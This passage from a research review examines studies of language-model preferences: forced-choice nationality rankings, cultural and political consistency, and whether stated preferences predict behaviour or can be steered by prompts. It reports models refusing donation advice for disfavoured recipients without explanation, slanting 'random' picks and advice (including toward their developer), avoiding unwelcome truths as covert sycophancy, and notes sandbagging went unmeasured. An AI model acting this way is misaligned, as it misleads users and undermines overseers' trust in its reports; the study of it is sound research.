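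This result complicates both readings. An accurate report of neutrality doesn't guarantee neutral choices, so GPT-4o's "no preference" can't prove that it would treat the countries equally. But although the simulated users had no colour preference by design, the forced choices still leaned in a systematic direction, presumably because the models associate risk with bright colours. A ranking of countries could likewise come from associations with their names rather than from a preference. The parallel is imperfect because the models were playing users with assigned tastes, not answering for themselves.

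In their limitations section, Mazeika and colleagues mention another possible source of the ranking. Their prompt describes each outcome as an observation about the world, and each model judges it against its own idea of what is normal. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. A preference for saving people in one country could therefore partly reflect the model's beliefs about conditions there rather than how much it values the people.

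Calling the preference "hidden" also assumes that the forced answer is the model's real preference and the neutral answer a cover, though training produced both. A judge who feels more sympathy for one defendant hasn't hidden a preference in any sense that matters to the defendants, as long as the judge decides the case impartially.

### Telling the two apart

The simplest way to test whether "no preference" reflects equal valuation would be to vary the number of lives. A model that values all lives equally should answer "no preference" between one Nigerian and one American, but it should prefer saving two Americans to saving one Nigerian. If it still answers "no preference" between one life and a hundred, it is using the answer to avoid the comparison. If it always saves the larger group, whatever their nationality, the case that it values lives equally becomes much stronger. If it states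 a preference between two Nigerians and one American but not between two Americans and one Nigerian, its neutral answer to the one-to-one choice hid a bias.

Researchers could also examine the probabilities behind the neutral answer. A model that prints "3" on the five-point scale also assigns some probability to "2" and "4". If these tiny probabilities consistently favour the countries at the top of the forced ranking, the tendency exists even when the model answers "3". Testing whether the tendency matters would require decisions in which nationality is only an incidental detail.

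Later replications have mostly kept the forced choice. Across the seven newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, the fits for countries predicted 93.4% of held-out choices on average, from 89.1% for GLM-5.1 to 95.2% for Kimi K2.5. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models. These replications are evidence about whether only GPT-4o gives orderly rankings when forced to choose, but they can't show what a neutral answer means.

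A test that adds the neutral option and unequal numbers would need 1,650 prompts per model, covering every pair of 11 countries at five ratios of lives, in both orders, with three repeats. That is less than 1% of the number Mazeika and colleagues used to fit one model's utilities.

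## Do preferences on a few topics predict preferences on others?

If a model keeps the same preference when researchers reword a question and add a neutral option, that still only shows its preference on the questions they asked. Khan and colleagues tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to characterise a model, and concluded that they aren't. Their experiment is weaker evidence about models than it seems, and more direct tests have given mixed results.

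### Grouping countries by their answers

Each of the five models answered the Hofstede survey as a person from each of thirteen countries. Khan and colleagues told the models that the goal was to convince other people reading the answers that a typical person from the country had chosen them. The answers gave each country a score on each of Hofstede's six dimensions.

The researchers then grouped the 65 countries using k-means, a standard clustering method. Each country was treated as a point with six coordinates. The method places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each country to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

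The researchers used the grouping based on all six dimensions as the reference, then repeated the process with every smaller set of dimensions, from one to five. If scores on two dimensions predicted the other four, a grouping based on those two should look much like the reference.

To measure the resemblance they used the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by looking at pairs. Suppose one grouping of six countries is ABC and DEF, and another is AB and CDEF. There are 15 possible pairs. The first grouping puts 6 of them together, the second puts 7 together, and they agree on 4 (AB, DE, DF and EF). Random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The index takes the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum, so

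$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} \approx 0.32$$

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Scores can also be negative. If the second grouping were ABD and CEF, the index would be −0.11.

When the researchers used few dimensions, the models' groupings matched the reference about as well as random groupings would. Agreement rose as they added dimensions and eventually passed 0.8. Real survey scores from the same countries showed much the same pattern, with slightly lower agreement at the top end.

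In the human data, combinations of dimensions that included indulgence matched the reference best, and those that included masculinity matched it worst. For the models, including uncertainty avoidance improved the match most, and including long-term orientation worsened it most.

### What the experiment supports

The rise to 0.8 is weak evidence that dimensions predict one another, because each combination of dimensions is compared with a grouping that already includes them. K-means uses squared distances, which add up across dimensions. If the six scores were equally spread out and unrelated, the squared distance on $k$ dimensions would still correlate, across pairs of countries, with the squared distance on all six at $\sqrt{k/6}$, which is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five. Agreement would therefore rise even if no dimension predicted any other. Comparing each combination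 with a grouping based only on the dimensions it leaves out would avoid this overlap.

The results for few dimensions are more informative. A single dimension did little better than chance, even though being part of the reference gave it an advantage.

But a few dimensions predicted the others no better in the human data. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that cultural dimensions correlate only partly across countries, and a set of six would be of little use if one or two could predict the rest. The experiment is a good reason not to infer a whole culture from a few dimensions, but it doesn't show a defect specific to language models.

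The models' data also mixes up differences between models with differences between cultures, because each model played a different thirteen countries. If GPT-4o gives milder answers than Mistral Large whatever the country, GPT-4o's countries will sit close together on several dimensions at once, and k-means will partly sort countries by the model that played them. That would make the groupings look more consistent, and might explain why the models slightly outdid the human data. Having every model play all 65 countries would have avoided this, but would have required about 23,400 prompts instead of 4,680.

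The experiment also doesn't quite test extrapolability as Khan and colleagues define it, because the clustering never compares a model's version of Japan with the real Japan. And since the models were impersonating people, it provides little evidence about what the models prefer by default.

### The same values in different settings

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested default priorities more directly. They wrote the 3,000 dilemmas between 16 values that Mahajan and colleagues later used. They ranked each model's values separately in the five most common settings and used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, to measure how well the rankings agreed. Alpha was 0.76 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.69 for GPT-4o, so a ranking from one setting predicts the ranking in another fairly well.

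Some of that agreement may come from how the dilemmas were made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each of 1,040 short questions into ten dilemmas in different contexts, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these dilemmas. Each question supplied about three on average, so the same conflict could appear in more than one context.

Many models also share priorities. All the leading models ranked privacy first or second and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom, so one model's ranking would predict much of another's. Their rankings of care are a better test of whether each model has its own priorities, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it tenth and eleventh. Those differences would be good evidence of distinct priorities if they held up in every setting.

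The rankings changed a lot depending on whether humans or other AIs were affected. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AIs, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. More capable models ranked priorities more similarly for humans and AIs (a rank correlation of 0.85 between capability and similarity). A model's priorities in dilemmas about humans are therefore a poor predictor of its priorities towards other AIs, particularly for less capable models.

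*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found that eight models' forced choices were only partly consistent across domains. Overall, four models put universalism (concern for all people and nature) first and four put security first. The split was also four to four in business and in technology, but in education Grok put self-direction first and Gemini put benevolence first. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured universalism about as often in healthcare as elsewhere (94.3% against 92.2%), but it favoured hedonism 21.2 percentage points more often and security 9.3 points less often. A model's top value seems to carry over to other domains better than its ranking of the remaining values.

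These values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the circle to write 1,440 questions that set opposing values against each other. They compared ten models' answers to these questions with the same models' answers to an ordinary values questionnaire.

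Benevolence and tradition gained priority in the conflicts in all ten models, and conformity lost priority in nine. On achievement and security, the models split five to five. Averaged across all the values, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction. That average would still have been 6.2 if each model had moved up or down at random, so the trend is real but less uniform than 7.8 suggests.

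Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that values depend on context, but the questionnaire might still predict choices in the conflicts. If tradition rises by about the same amount in every model, a researcher can add that amount to the questionnaire score and predict the conflicts well. Prediction depends on whether the models that rate tradition highest in the questionnaire also favour it most in the conflicts, which an average shift can't show. The comparison is also limited because models rate each value separately in the questionnaire, while a value's score in the conflicts depends on which values it is set against.

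### Political opinions

Political surveys make it easier to compare models with people, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) put 46 questions from a large American election survey to more than 40 models, telling each to answer as a US voter. It scored conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, then calculated the variance of each model's answers. The variance is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for one who splits evenly.

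The models' variance averaged 0.60, almost the same as for people who call themselves strong Republicans or strong Democrats (0.61) and lower than the median voter's 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means taking the same side on about 82% of questions, compared with 73% for the median voter. On this survey, the models were more consistent than most voters, although the abstract emphasises how they combine opposing partisan positions.

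A model's answers are easy to predict mostly because models share a political lean. Every model fell on the Democratic side overall, so someone who had never tested a particular model could guess the liberal answer and usually be right. *IssueBench* (2025) found a similar lean when models helped with writing. Their positions were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues.

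The exceptions are harder to predict. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Among the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared by topic, Claude was the most conservative on abortion, and Gemini the most conservative on climate. A general measure of how liberal these models are would not predict any of these three results.

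The survey lean also did not carry over to every kind of political question. When the models voted on Supreme Court cases, the median variance was 0.99, meaning they sided with the two parties' appointees almost equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the description of a case rarely makes it obvious which side is the conservative one. A model may need to recognise a question as political before its usual lean affects the answer.

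### Changing one view and watching the others

Researchers can also change a model's view on one topic and see whether its other views change too. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, told six models to answer a 57-item questionnaire as someone who cared about one particular thing, such as protecting the environment. The models gave high scores to values next to the prompted one on Schwartz's circle and low scores to values opposite it, though the prompt mentioned neither. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, the mismatch with the human pattern was 0.11, compared with 0.87 under a plain prompt.

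The results from the plain prompt don't justify the researchers' conclusion that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent values. Under that prompt, models sometimes gave nearly the same answers in all 300 runs, and a correlation can't exist without variation. A person who gave identical answers to the questionnaire 300 times would fail in the same way. The success with the other prompt also calls for some caution, because the models answered all 57 items in one go and could keep later answers in line with earlier ones.

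In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models left-wing or right-wing sample answers on up to nine topics, such as gun control and the death penalty, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano followed the political direction of the examples on both subjects and in all six languages tested. Most other models shifted less. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most of the models in that test shifted away from the examples' politics. A model that had inferred a political outlook from the examples would have reversed its answers along with the questions.

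Even the GPT-5 result isn't purely about new topics. Abortion was one of the nine example topics, and the researchers developed their 200 questions from a 20-item questionnaire that also includes abortion.

Training a model on one topic can shift its views on other topics more than prompting does. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, right-leaning in one version and left-leaning in another. The model's views on crime, the environment and culture moved in the same direction, while its opinions on matters such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt instead produced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other topics, especially for the right-leaning version.

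Some of these links are probably just associations between words. The right-trained model chose physical directions such as right, clockwise and starboard 54% of the time, up from 47%, while the left-trained model's rate fell to 42%. Economic theory gives no reason to prefer one physical direction over another. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support certain American sports teams changed some of its political answers and made them more variable.

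*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified two sets of neurons, the units that make up a network, in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Copying the activity of one set from a model trained to lean right into the original model moved the original's answers to the right on all six topics. Copying the other set mainly affected a single topic.

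So political topics are linked, at least in these models, but this doesn't show that a model's default opinions are politically consistent across topics. A model could be liberal on healthcare and conservative on policing, and training might push both opinions to the right without removing the difference between them.

### What to hold out, and what to beat

In the appendix to *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating individual people, GPT-4o predicted four people's opinions under three conditions: given the person's views on the same topic, given their views on a different topic, and given no information. In all five runs for each person, accuracy was highest with same-topic views, lower with different-topic views, and lowest with no information. Four people is far too few to establish how well opinions transfer between topics, but the design is useful because most studies of models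 lack these three conditions.

For models, the test should leave out a whole topic, such as policing, and predict a model's answers on it from its answers on all other topics. The model should answer without a persona, and the questions on different topics should not come from the same templates. The weakest prediction to compare against should use other models' average answers rather than no information, and the strongest should use some of the model's own answers on policing.

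Suppose we can predict 80% of a model's answers on policing from other models' answers. Adding the model's own views on other topics raises this to 83%, and adding its own views on policing raises it to 90%. The other topics then provide only three of the ten percentage points that the model's own views could add. A study that reported only the 83% would make extrapolation look much more successful than it was.

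Much of the data for this test already exists. Aldahoul and colleagues have answers from more than 40 models and 60,000 voters to the same 46 questions, on subjects including abortion, climate change, government spending, gun control, healthcare, immigration and policing. Leaving out one subject at a time and predicting the answers on it would show how much a model's other opinions improve the prediction, and whether they improve it more or less than a voter's do.

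## Do stated choices predict what a model does?

A model's opinions on healthcare might predict its opinions on policing without predicting how it behaves when given a task. The ten-for-one exchange of lives is worrying because of how the model might behave. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities could do real damage if the model also gives worse help to aid workers in low-ranked countries, but it harms nobody if it appears only when a researcher makes the model choose between nationalities.

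Mahajan and colleagues compared abstract priorities with decisions in dilemmas, but those decisions were also hypothetical. Several other experiments from 2026 measured a model's preferences and then tested whether they predicted its behaviour. In general, the preferences predicted behaviour well when it was similar to the original test, and badly or not at all when it was less similar. The most similar behaviour was another choice between the same options, followed by advice and refusals, and then the effort a model put into a task.

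### Random picks, advice and refusals

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 leisure activities around Los Angeles, such as hiking in a state park and bear hunting, from 0 to 100. In fresh conversations, a user then named two activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. A model that did so would have picked each activity about half the times it was offered. GPT-5.5 picked activities more often the higher it had rated them, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 100 activities.

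The bias shrank but did not disappear when GPT-5.5 had a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second. The model could have decided beforehand that an even last digit meant the first option, but it often read the clock first and chose the rule afterwards. The correlation was still 0.53. It fell to 0.14 when the model had a tool that flipped a fair coin, where heads conventionally means the first option.

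Claude Opus 4.8 was less predictable. At one reasoning setting, its correlation was 0.46 without tools and −0.24 with the clock. Its picks also followed its ratings of what would be good for the user more closely than its ratings of what it liked. Even for GPT-5.5, the two kinds of rating predicted the picks almost equally well, so the experiment can't fully separate a model's tastes from its concern for the user.

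Giving advice is further from the original test because the model is serving someone else's purposes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied donation advice from five leading models, labelled A to E. They first measured each model's preferences among 72 possible recipients using two multiple-choice methods, which produced rankings that correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. Simulated users, whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, then asked where to donate. No prompt told the models to act on their own preferences, but the preferences correlated with the recommendations at 0.94 to 0.98.

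These correlations are higher than those between the two elicitation methods. Recommending a recipient therefore seems to resemble the original test at least as closely as the second method does. This makes sense, because in both the recommendation task and the original test, the model reads two names and picks one. The result matters to users, who may take a model's ranking as neutral advice. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that doesn't involve picking a recipient.

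Refusals also followed preferences, though less closely. All five models refused to give donation advice more often for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In parts of the study, Slama and colleagues prevented refusals by writing the first words of the model's reply. Ordinary users don't do that, so they would be refused more often when asking about a low-ranked recipient, and would have no way of knowing why.

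A model can also slant its advice without recommending anything. Betley's group had a user ask for research papers relevant to a job offer that paid more but sounded less interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The researchers inferred a preference for Anthropic from slants like this one. They had not measured that preference beforehand, so the example doesn't test whether a stated preference predicts biased advice.

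### Reading questions and long tasks

The link was weaker when the recipient was unrelated to the task. Slama's group gave the models BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and told them that a particular recipient would benefit from the work. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence, and the opposite effect in a third model weakens that evidence further.

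Refusals also became inconsistent. Models A and B refused no reading questions. Model C refused more often for recipients it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69), Model D refused more often for recipients it ranked high (−0.54), and Model E showed no significant pattern. When the recipient ranked low, Model C was more likely to explain that answering would be cheating or otherwise unethical, although the recipient had no bearing on the question.

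On longer tasks, the recipient made no significant difference. These tasks were 53 problems from GAIA, which require a few steps with tools such as web search, and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench. Slama's group tested each model with its five favourite and five least favourite recipients.

However, the test could have detected only fairly large effects. Each model attempted every problem five times per recipient, for a total of 2,650 attempts on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. If about half the attempts succeed and all are independent, chance can produce a difference of around 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench, while the effect on BoolQ was less than 1 point. The effects on BoolQ and on the longer tasks also did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that preferences influence short tasks but not long ones.

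The researchers suggest two explanations for the small effects. Training rewards helpfulness so strongly that it may override preferences, which could then resurface when it is less clear what would be helpful. Or the rankings may be shallow associations, strong enough to settle a choice between two names but too weak to affect much else. In the published version, Slama and colleagues also say they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

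### Offering a model something it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman used writing tasks because a yes-or-no question leaves little room for extra effort. Seven models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from terminal illness.

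Each model wrote its entries in pairs. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own fitted ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

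This result could mean that the judges couldn't recognise better writing, or that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the competition again with the same outcome in both prompts, which was funding for treatment at a children's hospital. They added a plain request for effort to one of the prompts. Entries written after the request won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. So the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could recognise the improvement. The request made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

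Any overlooked effect of offering a model something it preferred was probably at most about an eighth as large as the effect of asking it to try harder. The top of the interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6%, is 3.6 points above an even split, while the request for effort produced a gain of 26.8 points.

But the request mentions effort directly, so the models' response to it doesn't show that they paid attention to the outcomes. Another comparison gives some reason to think they did. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against an entry for a competition with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. But this lower win rate may come from safety training, which discourages models from helping with harmful projects, and a trained reluctance need not involve weighing one outcome against another.

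Preferences could still affect effort in ways that this experiment would miss. In three of the four domains, both outcomes saved lives, and a model has no obvious reason to write a worse essay because winning would save fewer pandas. The reward was also uncertain, because better writing could only improve the chance of winning. People often care about outcomes without varying the quality of their work. A conscientious translator works equally hard for every client, but her views about which clients deserve to prosper affect which jobs she accepts.

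Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". This fairly describes their results on writing quality, but it is too strong as a claim about behaviour in general, partly because they did not test the most advanced models and because effort can show in ways other than quality.

### Trying again after a failure

Another test is whether stated preferences predict persistence. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to use a tool to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The tool always failed, and they counted each model's attempts before it gave up. The recipients ranged from The Humane League, an animal charity, to the Chinese Communist Party. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get $10. The correlation between these ratings and the average number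 of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 means that a recipient in the top half of Claude's stated preferences has about a 71% chance of also being in the top half for attempts. For Gemini, the chance is 64%. These figures are rough because each correlation is based on only about 16 recipients. The 95% interval for Claude's correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.85, and Gemini's extends below zero.

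The design differs from the writing competition in almost every respect.

| | Zhou and Ackerman | Betley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of preference | Forced choices between outcomes | Ratings from 0 to 100 |
| Measure of effort | Quality, as judged by other models | Number of attempts |
| How effort brings about the outcome | A better entry may win a contest | Another attempt may complete the payment |
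| Range of outcomes | High and low within one domain | Charities, political parties and others |
| Amount of data | 8,400 pairs of entries | 50 runs per recipient |

The most important difference from essay writing may be that a failed payment gives the model a new choice. After each error, it can try again or report back to the user, and even a weak preference could change some of those decisions. Counting payment attempts may therefore be more like a forced-choice test than it appears.

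Reluctance is another possible explanation. Betley's group left refusals out of the averages, but a model can be wary of a payment without refusing to make it. GPT-5.5 refused 47 of 50 requests to send money to the Trump campaign, leaving three runs to measure its persistence. If it gave up early in those, it may have been cautious about political payments in general and indifferent to whether the campaign got the money. Liking the recipient can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, harder than when the researchers named the same recipients.

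Another experiment in *Value Leakage* shows that a model's answers can change a great deal when they directly decide an outcome. A user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentioned a bet. In one version, an estimate above 30 million meant a donation to a good cause and a lower one meant a donation to a bad cause. Another version reversed this. Across nine such questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a model that ignored the bet.

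The estimates don't show that stated preferences predict behaviour, because the researchers inferred the models' values from the bias itself. The bias was at least nearly as strong when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. But the result helps explain the pattern across these studies. Models' preferences affected their responses mainly when the response itself determined the outcome, as with a recommendation, a random pick or another payment attempt, and had little or no effect when the model could only vary how well it did a task.

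### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues made models do the tasks they picked, so the choice itself had a consequence. In the test of tedium, for example, a model chose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, or between writing 4 metaphors and writing 8. Among tasks that needed equally long answers, models chose the smaller amount more often for tedious work than for creative work. This gap tended to be wider in more capable models.

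All 20 models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, so such a question would win only about 14% of comparisons with an otherwise equivalent one. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling an unwelcome truth by picking another question rather than by flattering the user. The models themselves labelled which questions were of this kind, and their labels agreed only moderately.

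This is better evidence about behaviour than a hypothetical choice, but it hardly tests extrapolation. Only the choice is measured, and the work that follows can't contradict it, because a model that chooses to convert 20 temperatures then converts 20 temperatures. The work is meant to give the choice consequences, as economists do when they pay people according to what they choose in an experiment, so that they have a reason to choose carefully. It is unknown whether converting another 20 temperatures is a burden to a model in any similar sense, and Wang's group acknowledges that the length of an answer is only a proxy for effort.

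We also can't infer from these choices how a model behaves when it has no alternative. A model that would rather answer a different question may still answer frankly when a user asks only the unwelcome one. The models preferred technical and scientific jobs to real estate jobs, but we don't know whether they do real estate work carelessly. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply to the occupational tasks after 300 tokens. The models didn't know about the limit, so it shouldn't have affected their choices, but it left no finished work to examine.

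Two additions would turn the experiment into a test of extrapolation. Researchers could offer the same pairs of tasks but tell the model it won't have to do either, and check whether it makes the same choices. They could also assign tasks at random and see whether each model does worse than other models on the tasks it would have avoided. The comparison matters because some tasks are harder for every model.

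In one part of the study, what models wrote freely predicted what they chose later. Wang and colleagues let each of 20 models write 20 essays on anything it liked, and a labelling model classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative. They then had a language model write questions that would prompt similar essays. When the 20 models could choose between these and real questions from Quora, nearly all preferred the generated questions to every category of human question. Style may explain some of this preference, since the models also preferred well-written questions and a model had written the generated ones.

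The models' essays were a poor guide to what they did when given free time and a set of tools. The essays were very similar, but the models then used their time differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tested more directly whether one kind of choice predicts another. Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) took 15 tests, most of them from behavioural economics, such as dividing tokens between themselves and another person or spending tokens to cancel carbon emission permits. The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew.

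In the public goods game, a player gives up tokens that are worth more to the two players together than to the giver alone. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them. In the third game, the players draw on a shared resource that can run out. Choices in each game also raise or lower an environmental score.

To compare the tests with the games, the researchers described both with one utility function, which apart from a scaling constant is

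$$U = w(1-a)X + waY - q\,|X-Y| + gE$$

Here $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the environmental score. The weight $w$ measures how much money matters, and $a$ measures altruism, from 0 for a player who cares only about its own earnings to 1 for one who cares only about the partner's. The weights $q$ and $g$ are for inequality and the environment.

Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.6 per token. If altruism is 0.5 and nothing else matters, contributing is worthwhile, because the player weighs both payoffs equally and the partner's gain is larger than the player's loss. If altruism is 0, only the player's loss counts, so contributing is not worthwhile.

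All three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the tests but close to 0 in every game. The environmental weight was also high in the tests and substantially lower in the games. The models were not playing an assigned character here, so these differences are in their default behaviour.

A selfish-looking move can also come from poor planning, for instance if a player fails to see that the partner will retaliate. Abels and colleagues allowed for this by including short-sightedness, random errors and a habit of repeating earlier moves in their statistical model. They also used the test answers to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no future moves to plan for. In all three games, every AI model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted.

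The change of setting might explain this even if the models' values are consistent, because players in a game usually try to win. The environmental scores may also not be comparable. The games represent the environment as abstract units, and a model that would spend tokens to cancel emission permits has no obvious reason to value those units. The researchers used only one description of each game, and a different wording might change the weights.

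Choices in one game predicted choices in another better than the tests did. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to choices in one game and used it, unchanged, to predict choices in another. Its predictions were generally at least as accurate as those based on an ideal player that knew the language model's instructed priorities and always acted on them. Some of this success must come from the instructions, because in this part of the study each language model was told to hold certain priorities and received the same instructions in both games.

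The results without instructions avoid that problem and support the same conclusion, since altruism was near zero in all three games. The models' concern for the partner was a local preference that stayed steady within the tests but did not carry over to the games. How a model plays a different game is probably a better predictor of how it will manage a shared resource than how it says it would divide money.

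## Can a prompt reliably give a model a chosen set of preferences?

A model whose default priorities differ between a questionnaire and a game could still be useful if people could tell it which priorities to adopt. For example, a hospital might instruct a model to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. The instruction could fail in three ways. The model might decide as before. Its decisions might change but reflect some other weighting, such as twenty to one. Or it might adopt the right weighting but also change something the hospital wanted left alone, such as how often it refers patients to a specialist.

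In the experiments so far, prompts have usually moved models' answers in the intended direction, but often not to the intended place.

### Answering for fifteen countries

Khan and colleagues tested steering with their 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions and the human answers from 15 countries. They tried two kinds of prompt. The first was essentially the prompt from their clustering experiment, which asked for the answers of a typical person from a given country. They created the second with DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for instructions and worked examples that improve a model's results. They gave DSPy the human answers to half the questions and tested the resulting prompt on the other half.

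Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point, with one coordinate from 0 to 1 for each question, and measured the distances between points. With the first prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. The optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The lowest ratios for any single model were 5.66 with the first prompt and 1.38 with the optimised one. They conclude that humans from other countries are better proxies for a country's preferences than a model told to imitate that country.

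GlobalOpinionQA, as Anthropic published it, gives the percentage of each country's respondents who chose each answer, not the answers of individual people. Khan and colleagues must therefore have reduced each country's responses to one number per question, perhaps the average answer or the most common one, but they don't say which.

If the comparison used national averages, a model could give a perfectly good answer and still seem far from the country it was meant to represent. Imagine a country where 40% of people call religion "very important", 30% "rather important", 20% "not very important" and 10% "not at all important". If these answers count as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the average is 0.33. A model playing a typical citizen could reasonably pick the most common answer, "very important", which is 0.33 from that average. The standard deviation between countries is 0.114, so two national averages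 are typically only about 0.16 apart. The model would therefore be about twice as far from the country as countries typically are from each other. A citizen picked at random would typically be just as far from the average as the model.

The numbers in this example are invented, but they suggest that a real person might score no better than 1.94. They can't explain 6.14, because six times 0.16 is nearly the full width of the scale, and even random answers would score only about 2.5. Either the countries were much closer together in this comparison than the 0.114 implies, or the calculation has a fault, such as mismatched scales for human and model answers. The paper's method description doesn't settle this, because it mentions distances between models where the results use distances between models and humans.

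If Khan and colleagues used the most common answers instead, the comparison is fairer, because countries and models would both be represented by whole answers. In that case, a ratio above 1 would mean that the models resembled the countries less than the countries resembled each other.

Under either reading, the result depends heavily on the prompt, because optimising it cut the ratio by about two-thirds. Neither reading shows whether the prompts moved the models towards their targets. To show that, we would need the same models' answers without a country in the prompt, and a check that a model playing a Nigerian came closer to Nigeria than to Japan. Anthropic's *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) found that naming a country made an earlier model's answers more like that country's, but the answers could also reflect stereotypes.

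### Stating the cost of a mistake

A national culture is a vague target, so it is hard to say how far a model has missed it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used numerical targets. The researchers described patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants.

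The researchers assumed that each decision has a cost:

$$\text{loss} = c_{FP}\,[\text{false alarm}] + c_{FN}\,[\text{missed illness}] + c_{D}\,[\text{deferral}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event in it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the patient has a 30% chance of being ill, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is the best choice. At a 60% chance of illness, the expected loss of diagnosing falls to 0.4, and diagnosing becomes the best choice.

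To infer the costs from decisions, we also need to know what the model believes. A model may diagnose a patient because it thinks the illness is likely, or because it puts a high cost on missing it. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of illness in a separate conversation. They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, assuming that a model chooses an action $a$ with probability

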